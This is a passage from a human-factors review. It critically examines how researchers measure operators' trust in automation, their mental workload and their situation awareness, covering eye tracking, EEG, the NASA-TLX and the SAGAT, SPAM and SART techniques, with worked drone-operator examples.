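Eye movements are more directly connected with trust than most body signals, because people have a reason to watch a machine they expect to fail. A 2023 study of automated parking, cited in the brain research discussed below, found that drivers spent more time watching a parking system they trusted less.

Patton's review found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, about twice as strong as the one between trust and reliance. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average comes from three correlations in two papers, one with 35 participants and one with six. She left out a fourth correlation, of +.35, because people in that study had to click for extra information instead of glancing at a display. The distinction is sensible, but including the fourth correlation weakens the average to −.14.

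NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University have studied how trust in automation relates to where people look, using the same kind of steering task and gauge alarm as the experiments that Yamani and colleagues analysed. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at the automated task less when they had more trust in the system's performance. It found no such relationship for trust in the system's process or purpose, the other two grounds for trust that Lee and See describe.

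This is consistent with people looking at the gauges to check whether the alarm is working. Believing that a system's designers meant well does not make its next alarm more likely to be correct. A single trust score that mixed all three grounds would probably have shown a weaker relationship. However, the evidence comes from only three experiments in one research programme, and they don't show whether the same holds outside the simulator.

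In a follow-up, *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people do a similar task in three sessions with an alarm system that was right 70% of the time. Over the sessions, people trusted the system's performance more and looked at the gauges less. Describing the system as automation or as an autonomous agent made no difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that experience can help people calibrate their trust to what a system can do. That may be true, but growing complacency would also raise trust and reduce attention. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare people's trust with the alarm's 70% accuracy, or check whether people began to miss its mistakes.

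People may also look away because they are busy. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier work in which a harder steering task made people look at the alarm system less and trust it less. The explanation offered there is that people with less time to watch the system perceived its behaviour less accurately. So less looking accompanied more trust in the pooled experiments but less trust when the steering became harder. Researchers can't infer trust from eye tracking unless they also know how demanding the person's other tasks are.

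### Predicting questionnaire answers from the work itself

The most careful attempt to replace all three kinds of questionnaire at once is *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Colorado Boulder. It tested "embedded measures", which come from actions operators already take as part of the job.

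Fifteen people each flew 12 short simulated dockings with a space station. In each, they steered with a joystick for 50 seconds to keep the station centred. When they had attention to spare, they pressed a button whenever a light changed colour and called out their distance and fuel use. Then they had 20 seconds to set their spacecraft's voltage to 100 or 200, using a noisy gauge and a recommendation from an autonomous system that was right on nine of the 12 trials. Participants earned bonuses for steering accurately, choosing correctly and choosing quickly.

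Kintz and colleagues measured trust by the time participants took to confirm the voltage, assuming that people who trusted the recommendation would accept it sooner. They measured workload by how long the light stayed on before the participant responded, and situation awareness by the percentage of callouts the participant made on time. After each trial, participants filled in the Jian scale, a ten-level workload scale and a questionnaire rating their own awareness. Participants also wore eye, heart, breathing and skin sensors, but for a different investigation.

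The researchers then used regression to predict the questionnaire answers, multiplying each predictor by a weight and adding up the results. The simplest model had only the embedded measure. The second could also use information about the task, such as how difficult the steering was and whether the gauge agreed with the recommendation. The third added each participant's background. Two further models were fitted to each individual, one with a personal starting point and the other with personal weights as well.

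A model with enough predictors can fit almost any data, so the important test is how well it predicts data it has not seen. Kintz and colleagues left out one participant at a time, fitted the model to the others and predicted that participant's answers. For trust and awareness, the scores below are 0 if the model does no better than guessing the average and 1 if it is perfect. For workload, the table gives the share of predictions within one level of the participant's own rating.

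| What the model could use | Trust | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded measure only | −.02 | .01 | 56% |
| Plus task information | .18 | .51 | 71% |
| Plus participant's background | .48 | .23 | 75% |

On their own, the embedded measures were almost useless for predicting a new person's trust and awareness ratings. Kintz and colleagues say researchers should not equate such measures with the states themselves, as several earlier studies had. However, they describe the combined models as accurate.

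The combined models look weaker given the inputs they used. The background item behind the large improvement for trust was a score from a questionnaire on people's attitudes to monitoring automation, so the best trust model predicted one questionnaire partly from another. The best model for awareness in a new person used mainly the difficulty of the steering and how well the person steered, and did not use the callouts.

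In the third awareness model, adding background information improved the fit to the original data but lowered the score for new people from .51 to .23. Small samples can easily mislead in this way. One of the model's predictors was handedness, and only one of the 15 participants was left-handed. The workload result is also less impressive than it sounds. A model using the light alone came within one level 56% of the time, and the best model predicted the exact level for a new person only 37% of the time.

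Personal models could not be tested on new people, so Kintz and colleagues tested them on single trials they had left out. For trust, the model with personal weights fitted the original data best (.78) but predicted the left-out trials worse (.22) than the third model (.55). Twelve trials per person are too few to estimate that many personal weights. A longer period with each operator might give better results.

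### The questionnaire as the standard

Kintz and colleagues judged their models by how well they reproduced the questionnaires they hoped to replace. A larger sample would not remove this more basic limit, because even a model that matched the questionnaires perfectly would share their faults. If the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings, the model's estimates will be too. Kintz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their awareness questionnaire, whose answers also reflect people's confidence, workload and performance. Since their model predicted those answers from task difficulty and steering performance, it may have estimated workload as much as awareness.

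When a model and a questionnaire disagree, the researcher cannot tell which is wrong, because the questionnaire's accuracy is also in doubt. Suppose a participant rates her trust as high but takes 15 seconds to confirm the voltage. She may trust the system less than she admits, or the gauge may have been hard to read that time.

Such a model can still be useful, because it could estimate during a docking what an astronaut would have answered if someone had been able to stop and ask. The phrase "subjectively reported" in the paper's title describes this goal accurately. To show that a model does more, researchers have to predict something that matters independently of the questionnaire, such as whether people accept wrong recommendations. In the Colorado experiment, participants overrode 35 of the 45 wrong recommendations and accepted the other 10. A trust estimate that identified those 10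 in advance would be valuable whatever the questionnaires showed, although 10 cases are far too few to build a model on.

### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

Brain measures do not require people to describe their own state. The usual method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often average the recording over many repetitions of the same event, such as a mistake, to find the brain's typical response to it.

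In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) used this method with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Participants watched what they believed was a machine learning model identify letters as S or H. It was right 90% of the time in some blocks and 60% in others. In half the blocks it was better at one letter than the other. After each block, participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 5.

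Stites and colleagues examined three responses to the model's mistakes. An early negative signal, which usually appears when people make an error themselves, did not appear. Mistakes did produce a positive signal about 200 milliseconds after the model's answer, but it was no larger when the model was more accurate. A later positive signal, after 500 to 700 milliseconds, was larger for mistakes by the 90%-accurate model, presumably because those were more surprising.

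They then correlated the size of each response with the trust ratings in each of the four types of block. Only one of the 12 correlations was significant. In the 60% blocks with a better and a worse letter, people with a smaller late response reported more trust (−.49). Among 24 people, a single correlation that large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. But if the 12 correlations were independent and there were no real relationships, at least one would be that large about 18% of the time. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, which Stites and colleagues had hoped to replicate, higher trust instead accompanied a larger response, in the earlier of the two positive signals.

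The simple ratings were better than the electrodes at picking up a difference in the model's accuracy. When the model was right 80% of the time on one letter and 40% on the other, participants rated their trust higher for the first letter, but their brain responses to the model's mistakes did not differ between the two.

Participants also watched the model without having to act on its answers, and its mistakes had no consequences for them. This situation hardly calls for trust under Lee and See's definition, and Stites and colleagues list the lack of risk as a limitation. They recommend measuring brain responses mainly as a research tool, for example to learn which mistakes people notice or to improve questionnaires.

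### One signal, several causes

*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer a state of mind from body signals. In the study, 13 people rode in a simulated automated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. The researchers recorded EEG and eye movements, and participants filled in the Jian trust scale after each drive.

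Trust fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one. The number of long fixations, in which the eyes stay still for more than 400 milliseconds, rose in both, from 115 in the normal drive to 134 in the aggressive one and 201 in the hesitant one. Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations during hesitant driving may reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions, but the participants' ratings give little support for this. The hesitant car also stopped for long periods on the same route. If that drive took longer, people would have made more long fixations without paying attention any differently.

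The EEG results are also open to several interpretations. Power at the front of the head fell in both unusual drives compared with the normal one. Li and colleagues link this region to workload, describe the overall pattern as heightened vigilance, and suggest it may also be a sign of distrust. All three are plausible, but so is tiredness or boredom, because everyone did the normal drive first. Li and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not claim a direct statistical link between the brain and eye measures.

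Inferring a mental state from a signal in this way is called reverse inference. Even if an experiment shows that distrust produces a certain brain pattern, someone who shows the pattern may not be distrustful, because other states may produce it too. Stites and colleagues state that no brain response is specific to trust in automation. The late response in their experiment resembles responses other researchers have recorded when people spot a rare target, read an ungrammatical sentence or hear a phrase that breaks musical rules.

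As a hypothetical example, suppose a brain pattern appears in 80% of the moments when a driver distrusts the car, and in 40% of all other moments because of traffic, effort or fatigue. If the driver distrusts the car 10% of the time, then in 1,000 moments the pattern will appear in 80 of the 100 distrustful ones and 360 of the other 900. A car that treated the pattern as a sign of distrust would be right only 80 times out of 440, or 18%.

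A second signal helps if it has different causes. Suppose the driver's hand moves towards the wheel in 70% of distrustful moments and 20% of others, and these movements are otherwise unrelated to the brain pattern. The two signals would then appear together in 56 distrustful moments and 72 others, so a car that inferred distrust when it detected both would be right 44% of the time. But if heavy traffic causes both signals, they will often appear together for that reason, and the second will add much less. The agreement between brain and eye signals in the driving study has this weakness, since vigilance could affect both.

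Researchers can also vary the possible causes separately. In a driving simulator, they could make the car's mistakes more frequent in both light and heavy traffic, and check whether the signal changes with the mistakes or with the traffic. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, note that interpreting body signals still requires slow labelling by hand or tightly controlled tasks whose results are difficult to generalise. A signal that tracks distrust in the simulator may therefore reflect something else on a real road.

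## The NASA Task Load Index

Researchers usually measure mental workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX. Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed it in the 1980s, mainly for aviation, but it is now used much more widely. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction (HCI), used it. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, and all but two used the TLX.

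In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They point out that it has no physical unit and no objective standard. Nobody can check a workload rating against the true workload the way they can check a thermometer against melting ice.

### Six ratings and 15 comparisons

According to NASA's manual, operators complete the TLX in two parts. In one, they mark a point on a line for each of six subscales, and each mark becomes a rating from 0 to 100. In the other, they compare the subscales in pairs, 15 in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5.

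Suppose a drone operator has just finished a shift and gives these answers:

| Subscale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and so on it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 60 | 3 | 180 |
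| Performance | How successful she was, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform that well | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

Her weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw TLX", here 310 ÷ 6 = 51.7. The weighted score is 14 points higher because she gave most weight to the subscales she rated highest. Physical demand lowers her raw score but has no effect on the weighted one.

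A low rating on the performance subscale unexpectedly means that the operator did well. NASA acknowledged in the manual that this order "has been confusing for some people". An operator who did very well but marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to her raw score. Taylor (2026) confirmed in *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the design of the TLX, that the reversed subscale contributes to wrong answers.

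### Whether the weights help

Hart and Staveland used weights because people understand workload differently. One person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was, and another's how hard they tried. The weights also show where the workload came from, which a single score does not show.

However, the comparisons constrain the weights more than operators may realise. *Weight watchers* explains that anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the most important subscale always gets a third of the total. Suppose the drone operator believes that mental demand caused 80% of her workload and the other five subscales 4% each. Those weights would give her a score of 73, but the 15 comparisons cannot produce them.

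Babaei and colleagues consider the weights obsolete. They cite a 1991 analysis which concluded that averaging several ratings had reduced the variation in scores between people, and that the weights had contributed nothing. Hart later reviewed 29 comparisons of weighted and raw scores. Some found the raw score more sensitive, some less and some the same, so she suggested that researchers could use either.

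Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, quote that remark but defend the full procedure because the weights add information about each person. Participants answered a question about a chart, filled in the TLX, and then used the TLX again to rate the workload of filling it in. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the ratings alone, and people found it more frustrating. Only 20 people finished the study, seven of them with the full version, so these differences are uncertain. But among those seven, the average weighted score for the chart task was 65.29, while the raw score from the same answers was 51.81, so readers need to know which score a paper reports.

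### One name for many questionnaires

Papers often don't say how they scored the TLX. Babaei and colleagues read 75 of the CHI papers closely. Fourteen stated that they used the raw score and two the weighted score, while most did not say. Fourteen reported changing the response scale, seven of them to seven points and four to 10. Across the sample, researchers used 22 terms for what they were measuring, among them "task difficulty" and "cognitive load", which is a separate concept that comes from educational psychology. NASA is partly responsible for this inconsistency, since it has published versions with different labels and in one place described the subscales as having seven points.

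Recent studies still use different rating scales. Participants in *Just Like This* (2026) moved sliders from 0 to 100 in steps of five, while *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) scored each subscale from 0 to 21. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robots that help people with dementia take their medicine, used ratings from 1 to 10 and rescaled the average to 0–100. One of its six questions was how successful the person had been, with 10 as the most successful, and the scoring rule in the appendix does not mention reversing that rating. If the researchers did not reverse it, someone who gave the lowest answer to the other five questions would score 17 if they chose 10 for success and 0 if they chose 1.

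*Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, reports that TLX results also depend on smaller choices about how the scales look and how researchers round the marks. Taylor found that response format and rounding significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that format might change which differences in an experiment come out as significant. Rounding a mark to the nearest multiple of five moves it by at most 2.5 points, and these errors mostly cancel out, but always rounding up adds about 2.5 points on average. On a seven-point scale stretched to run from 0 to 100, neighbouring answers are almost 17 points apart.

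The evidence conflicts on whether paper and screen versions give the same ratings. *Evaluation of Electronic Formats of the NASA Task Load Index*, a NASA study, found no significant difference between a paper form and an electronic copy. Babaei and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment as showing higher ratings on a computer, but Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite the same experiment as showing that the two versions were comparable.

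### What the numbers allow

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) argue in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that the ratings do not support the arithmetic that combines six of them into one score. Their argument relies on the levels of measurement that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out in 1946. A standard format would not answer this objection.

| Level | What the numbers show | Example | What researchers can do |
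|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which group something belongs to | Numbers on football shirts | Count |
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race | Also rank and take medians |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Degrees Celsius | Also subtract and average |
| Ratio | Equal steps from a true zero | Weight | Also say "twice as much" |

Bolton and colleagues found that researchers can usually treat the six subscales as interval when they analyse groups, but only as ordinal for an individual. A researcher can therefore compare a group's average mental demand on two tasks, but one person's ratings show only which task was more mentally demanding, not by how much. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the weighted and raw overall scores are meaningless, and they recommend analysing the six subscales without combining them.

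For example, suppose an operator rates a day shift at 70 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and a night shift at 45 and 50. The day shift looks harder, averaging 50 on these two subscales to the night shift's 47.5. But if her ratings only show order, any other numbers in the same order describe her experience equally well. If the night shift's frustration rating were 60 instead of 50, that shift would average 52.5 and look harder. In both versions the day was more mentally demanding and the night more frustrating, but her answers don't determine which was worse overall.

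Interval ratings alone do not justify adding the subscales together. Suppose a new display lowers a group's mental demand by 10 points and raises its frustration by 10. Adding these changes requires knowing whether 10 points of frustration are as much workload as 10 points of mental demand. The raw score assumes that they are. The weights do not show this either, because the comparisons record only which subscale mattered more, not how many points of one equal a point of the other.

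A TLX score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because the scale has no true zero. Babaei and colleagues also cite evidence that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so the same difference in scores can represent different changes in workload at different points on the scale.

### The case for keeping it

The objection matters most when the subscales disagree. If a new display lowers all six ratings, the total falls whatever the weights, even if the ratings are only ordinal. Many comparisons between a good design and a bad one are probably like this, and the single score is a harmless summary of them.

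Hart and Staveland report that people differ widely in the ratings they give a task but rank tasks by workload quite consistently. According to the manual, TLX scores vary much less between people than single overall workload ratings do.

The TLX is also free and familiar. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 fighter pilots. They defend the TLX as quick, sensitive and unobtrusive, but suggest dropping dimensions that matter little in a simulator. In the drone example, dropping physical demand would raise the raw score from 51.7 to 60.

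Combining the six subscales into one score requires better evidence that they belong together. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) found that the original publication included a test of validity but no test of factor structure and no measure of consistency.

Advice on reporting NASA-TLX scores is contradictory. Bolton and colleagues recommend reporting only the subscales. Babaei and colleagues criticise 20 of the 75 papers they reviewed for never calculating the total, since Hart and Staveland chose the subscales for their correlation with overall workload. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo add that testing six subscales separately requires a statistical correction for the number of tests. Reporting all six averages along with the total takes little effort and lets readers see whether the subscales moved together. Researchers should decide before the experiment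 which of these scores they will use to test their hypothesis.

### A harder task with the same score

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the TLX detects a change in difficulty. They had 98 people type sentences online using only the space bar. The computer highlighted groups of letters in turn, and people pressed the bar when it reached the group they wanted. Each highlight lasted one second for one group of people and half a second for the other. The faster group needed 11.81 highlights per character, compared with 5.64 in the slower group, and Babaei and colleagues took this as proof that the faster version was harder. Yet the average raw TLX was 48 for the faster version and 52 for the slower one, a difference that was not significant.

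This result is weaker evidence against the TLX than it seems. Twice as many highlights at twice the speed take about the same time, so on these averages both groups typed about two words a minute. The faster version may not have felt much harder. Each person also experienced only one speed, and Hart and Staveland had warned that people are unlikely to remember standard examples of low, medium and high workload to judge a task against. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a reference task makes such scales less sensitive. Their result is a good reason not to compare the TLX scores of different groups, but it is less relevant to experiments in which the same people rate several versions of a task.

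### Measures that respond but disagree

The participants also filled in the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 items about demands on particular abilities, such as short-term memory and speech recognition. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only .23. Both questionnaires had reasonable internal consistency (alpha = .74 and .81), and correcting for their unreliability raises the correlation to only about .30.

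Physiological measures of workload also agree poorly with one another. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (2014), Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues had 150 people supervise a simulated unmanned vehicle while watching for threats, for changes on a display, or for both at once. The researchers recorded brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heart rhythm and eye movements, and collected workload ratings. Several of the measures responded to task difficulty, as workload measures should. A factor analysis would have found a general workload factor if they all reflected one underlying state, but it found several factors, each tied to a single bodily system. In a follow-up article, *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues concluded that general workload is not well defined and advised caution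 in judging individual operators.

Like trust and reliance, two workload measures can rise together as conditions change and still give different rankings of individual people. Suppose a manager lists the 20 most overloaded of 100 operators, once by ratings and once by heart rate. If the two measures are unrelated across people, the lists will have only about four names in common.

Part of the explanation is that each signal has its own causes. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) found that blink counts were related to every TLX subscale when people tracked a target on a screen, but to none when they did a communications task. People blink less when they have to watch something closely, so blinks probably reflect visual demand. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* describes heart rate rising because people were squatting. In *Measuring and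 reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, skin conductance, which increases with sweat, had no significant correlation with a surgical version of the TLX. The correlations ranged from −.06 to .35 across six rating scales and four conditions.

In *What do subjective workload scales really measure* (2019), Matthews, de Winter and Hancock suggest that workload ratings may describe people's perceptions of themselves, which are only loosely related to how the brain is working. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, recommends combining ratings, performance and body signals, but acknowledges that interpreting them together is difficult. When the measures conflict, researchers have no agreed way to decide which to believe.

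### Scientific constructs or folk models

This disagreement bears on an older dispute over whether workload and situation awareness are scientific concepts. In articles from 2002 to 2010, Sidney Dekker and several co-authors, including David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, argued that they are folk models, everyday explanations that replace one label with another and that no evidence could refute. For example, if investigators report that a drone crashed because its operator lost situation awareness, and their only evidence is that she did not notice the ridge, they have described the crash again without explaining it.

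Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a construct such as workload is not a statement of fact, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is falsifiable. Researchers can still measure workload and use it to make falsifiable predictions. For example, an experiment could refute the prediction that operators who rate their workload above 70 will miss more alarms.

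De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, tries to resolve the dispute with measurement theory. Psychologists had already had a similar argument. In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that sensations such as loudness are not quantities, because nobody can add two of them together as they can lay two rods end to end. Stevens answered that measurement only requires assigning numbers by a consistent rule. The statistician David Hand later placed all measurements on a continuum from representational to operational. Length is representational because its numbers reflect relations between things in the world. When a measurement is operational, the procedure defines what it measures, and researchers judge it by its usefulness, above all for prediction. De Winter places workload and situation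 awareness near the operational end.

This is a reasonable answer to Dekker, and also to Bolton, because an operational score can combine ratings in any way that predicts well. But it sets two requirements that the TLX meets poorly. If the procedure defines workload, it has to stay the same, and a weighted score on a 100-point scale and a raw score on a seven-point scale, strictly speaking, measure different things. The scores also have to predict something. In the typing experiment they correlated −.23 with typing speed, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in speed between people. De Winter found no sign that researchers had gradually improved the TLX. He attributes its dominance to the Matthew effect, in which something becomes more popular because it is already widely used.

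Situation awareness may be easier to defend than workload, because researchers can check an operator's beliefs against the facts.

### Long waits and sudden peaks

The workload of supervising automation is hard to measure with the TLX because it changes so much during a shift. Suppose a drone operator has almost nothing to do for 28 minutes and then deals with an emergency for two. If her workload could be scored from moment to moment, it might be 10 during the wait and 90 in the emergency, but the average would be (28 × 10 + 2 × 90) ÷ 30 = 15.3.

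After a shift, a drone operator gives one set of NASA-TLX ratings for the whole period. Babaei and colleagues describe a theory in which such ratings reflect the peak, average and total workload over time, but nobody knows how much each contributes. She could honestly report a score of 20 or 80 for the same shift, and a manager might give her more drones to supervise after a 20 and fewer after an 80.

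The operator also has to rely on memory. Hart and Staveland explain that each moment's experience replaces the last, so people can later judge only what they happened to remember. NASA's manual suggests showing operators a video of their work and stopping it after each segment for ratings. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings collected with a replay correlated highly with those given at the time. These results support rating a replay in segments, but not giving a single rating from memory after half an hour of waiting.

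The Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a single question that operators answer repeatedly during a task, can show how workload rises and falls. But *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a study of brain measures of workload, points out that answering questions can rouse someone from a monotonous task, so the questions can disturb the low workload that researchers want to study. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory would prefer to monitor its pilots' bodies continuously. That avoids the interruption but brings back the problem of body signals that disagree with one another.

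The TLX is also badly suited to measuring underload, where people have so little to do that their performance suffers. None of the six subscales covers boredom or sleepiness, and NASA removed fatigue from an earlier version because it seemed irrelevant to workload. The low end of the frustration subscale includes feeling "relaxed and complacent". Complacency is one of the main dangers when people supervise automation, but it lowers an operator's score, which researchers usually read as a good result.

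### No accepted limits

No accepted TLX score marks the point at which underload ends or overload begins. Two large reviews, summarised by Babaei and colleagues, show only which scores are typical. One covered 556 papers and found an average of 42. The other collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, and the scores ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. Typical values varied with the kind of task, the setting and the operators' experience. Two samples of people who only had to wait scored 12.0 and 14.8. A score of 13 could therefore come from an easy task or from an operator watching a screen on which nothing happens.

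Overload is also hard to define. The drone operator in the first example scores 24 points above the average of 42 with weighting and 10 points above it without. Even with one version of the TLX, performance can hold up for a while as workload rises, because people who are struggling may work harder or lower their goals. Poor performance can also raise the ratings, because people who see themselves failing feel more loaded.

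A team could still set a limit on scores for its own operators, on one task and with one version of the questionnaire. It would have to vary the demands widely, including long periods with almost nothing to do, and record missed alarms along with the scores. If operators miss alarms at both low and high scores, the team would need to pay as much attention to a low score as to a high one.

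## Tests of what the operator knows: SAGAT, SPAM and SART

Researchers can test an operator's beliefs about a situation by checking them against the facts. With the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause a simulation to ask the operator questions. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask while the task runs. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire on which operators rate their own awareness. It is much easier to use than either test, but it does not measure whether the operator's beliefs are correct.

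### Stopping the simulation

Endsley introduced SAGAT in 1988. Before writing SAGAT questions, researchers have to work out what a particular operator needs to know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the usual method, goal-directed task analysis. Researchers interview experts in the job, list the operator's goals and the decisions each goal requires, and write down the information needed for each decision at Endsley's three levels (perceiving, comprehending and projecting).

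An operator might supervise four drones, A to D, as they inspect power lines near an airport. Her goals include keeping them out of the airport's airspace and getting each one back before its battery runs out. Researchers turn these goals into questions and run a simulated shift. At a random moment, they stop the simulation and blank the screens. She answers the questions from memory, and they compare her answers with the simulator's record.

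| Level | Question | Her answer | Simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which drone has the least battery left? | C | C |
| 1 | How high is drone B flying? | 60 m | 62 m |
| 2 | Which drones are off their planned route? | None | B |
| 2 | Which drones have too little battery to finish their route? | C | C |
| 3 | Which drones will enter the airport's airspace within two minutes unless someone acts? | None | B |
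| 3 | Which drone will have to turn back first? | C | C |

If the researchers decided beforehand to accept any altitude within 5 metres, she scores two out of two at level 1, and one out of two at each of levels 2 and 3. She read drone B's altitude correctly but did not realise the drone was drifting, so she did not foresee where it would go. Drawing each drone's planned route next to its position might help her, but a larger altitude reading would not. The researchers then restart the simulation and stop it again later. To compare two displays, they calculate the percentage of correct answers to each question across many operators and freezes.

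Scoring the levels separately can show how automation affects operators. Green and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Endsley in which people who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well (level 2) than people who worked with partial automation or none.

For most of a quiet shift, no drones are off their route, so an operator who never looked at the map could correctly answer "none" when asked which ones are. If a drone is off course for two minutes of a 30-minute shift, a random freeze has a 1 in 15 chance of falling within those two minutes, and the chance that at least one of three random freezes does is only 19%. Researchers who want to know whether operators notice rare problems therefore have to schedule some freezes during those problems, mix them with random ones and score the two kinds separately.

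### Asking while the task runs

Durso and others introduced SPAM in 1995. The screens stay on, and a signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. She accepts it when she has attention to spare, and the researchers time how long she takes to answer correctly, counting a faster answer as better awareness.

An operator who has forgotten which battery is lowest, but knows where to look, would fail the SAGAT question and answer the SPAM question in two seconds. Giving her credit for the SPAM answer is reasonable if she always has the screen in front of her at work, but less so if she may have to act before she can look.

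SPAM lets operators choose when to answer, which can bias its measurements toward calm moments. If a question arrives just as drone B starts to drift, the operator may deal with the drone and accept the question 40 seconds later. Her quick answer then describes the situation after the problem has passed. Endsley's (2021) review of 243 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, lists this sampling bias among SPAM's faults. Answer times also depend on how busy the operator is and whether she favors speed or accuracy.

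Endsley concluded that SAGAT was a better test than SPAM. SAGAT was sensitive to differences in awareness in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for SPAM and 73% for real-time probes, which also question operators during the task. SPAM interfered with operators' work in 40% of the studies she examined. She found that SAGAT did not interfere with performance or rely too heavily on memory.

Endsley invented SAGAT, and her method of counting successes may favour it. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. A study that tests ten questions separately at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if awareness did not change, so the 94% figure probably overstates how often a single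 SAGAT score detects a real difference. Bakdash and colleagues also object that Endsley treated non-significant results as evidence that a test did not interfere. The studies of awareness and performance that they re-examined had a median of 24 participants, too few to rule out a modest disruption.

### Rating one's own awareness

SART has ten items in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how alert the operator was, how well she concentrated and divided her attention, and how much mental capacity she had to spare. Understanding covers how much information she had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. The overall score is the sum of the ratings for understanding and supply, minus the sum of the ratings for demand:

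Awareness = understanding + supply − demand

SART has three items for demand, four for supply and three for understanding, so if each is rated from 1 to 10, scores can range from −23 to 67. Suppose the operator who missed drone B's drift and a colleague who noticed and corrected it both fill in the questionnaire after their shifts.

| | Understanding | Supply | Demand | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
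| Missed the drift | 23 | 27 | 7 | 43 |
| Noticed the drift | 20 | 26 | 19 | 27 |

The first operator had a quiet shift, or thought she had, and scores 12 points higher than her colleague, whose score is lower because he knew the situation was unstable. Her ratings may be honest, since people cannot report that they are unaware of something.

The score also depends on how people use the rating scales. Because supply has one more item than demand, anyone who marks the same number throughout scores four times that number, which is 20 for all 5s and 32 for all 8s.

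### Higher scores with the screens off

A recent experiment illustrates these problems. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten quiet seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. They could come from eight ground-level positions around the car and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

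Participants watched camera views on three monitors, wore a vest that vibrated at a spot matching the direction of each threat, or did both. The monitors were off when they used only the vest. Everyone did three trials in each of the six conditions. Participants pressed a key when they felt ready and said how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. They then filled in SART and the NASA-TLX. The table gives the average rating per item for the three parts of SART, and the overall scores.

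| | Understanding | Supply | Demand | Overall SART | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens | 4.99 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car, vest | 5.27 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 23.69 | 4.64 |
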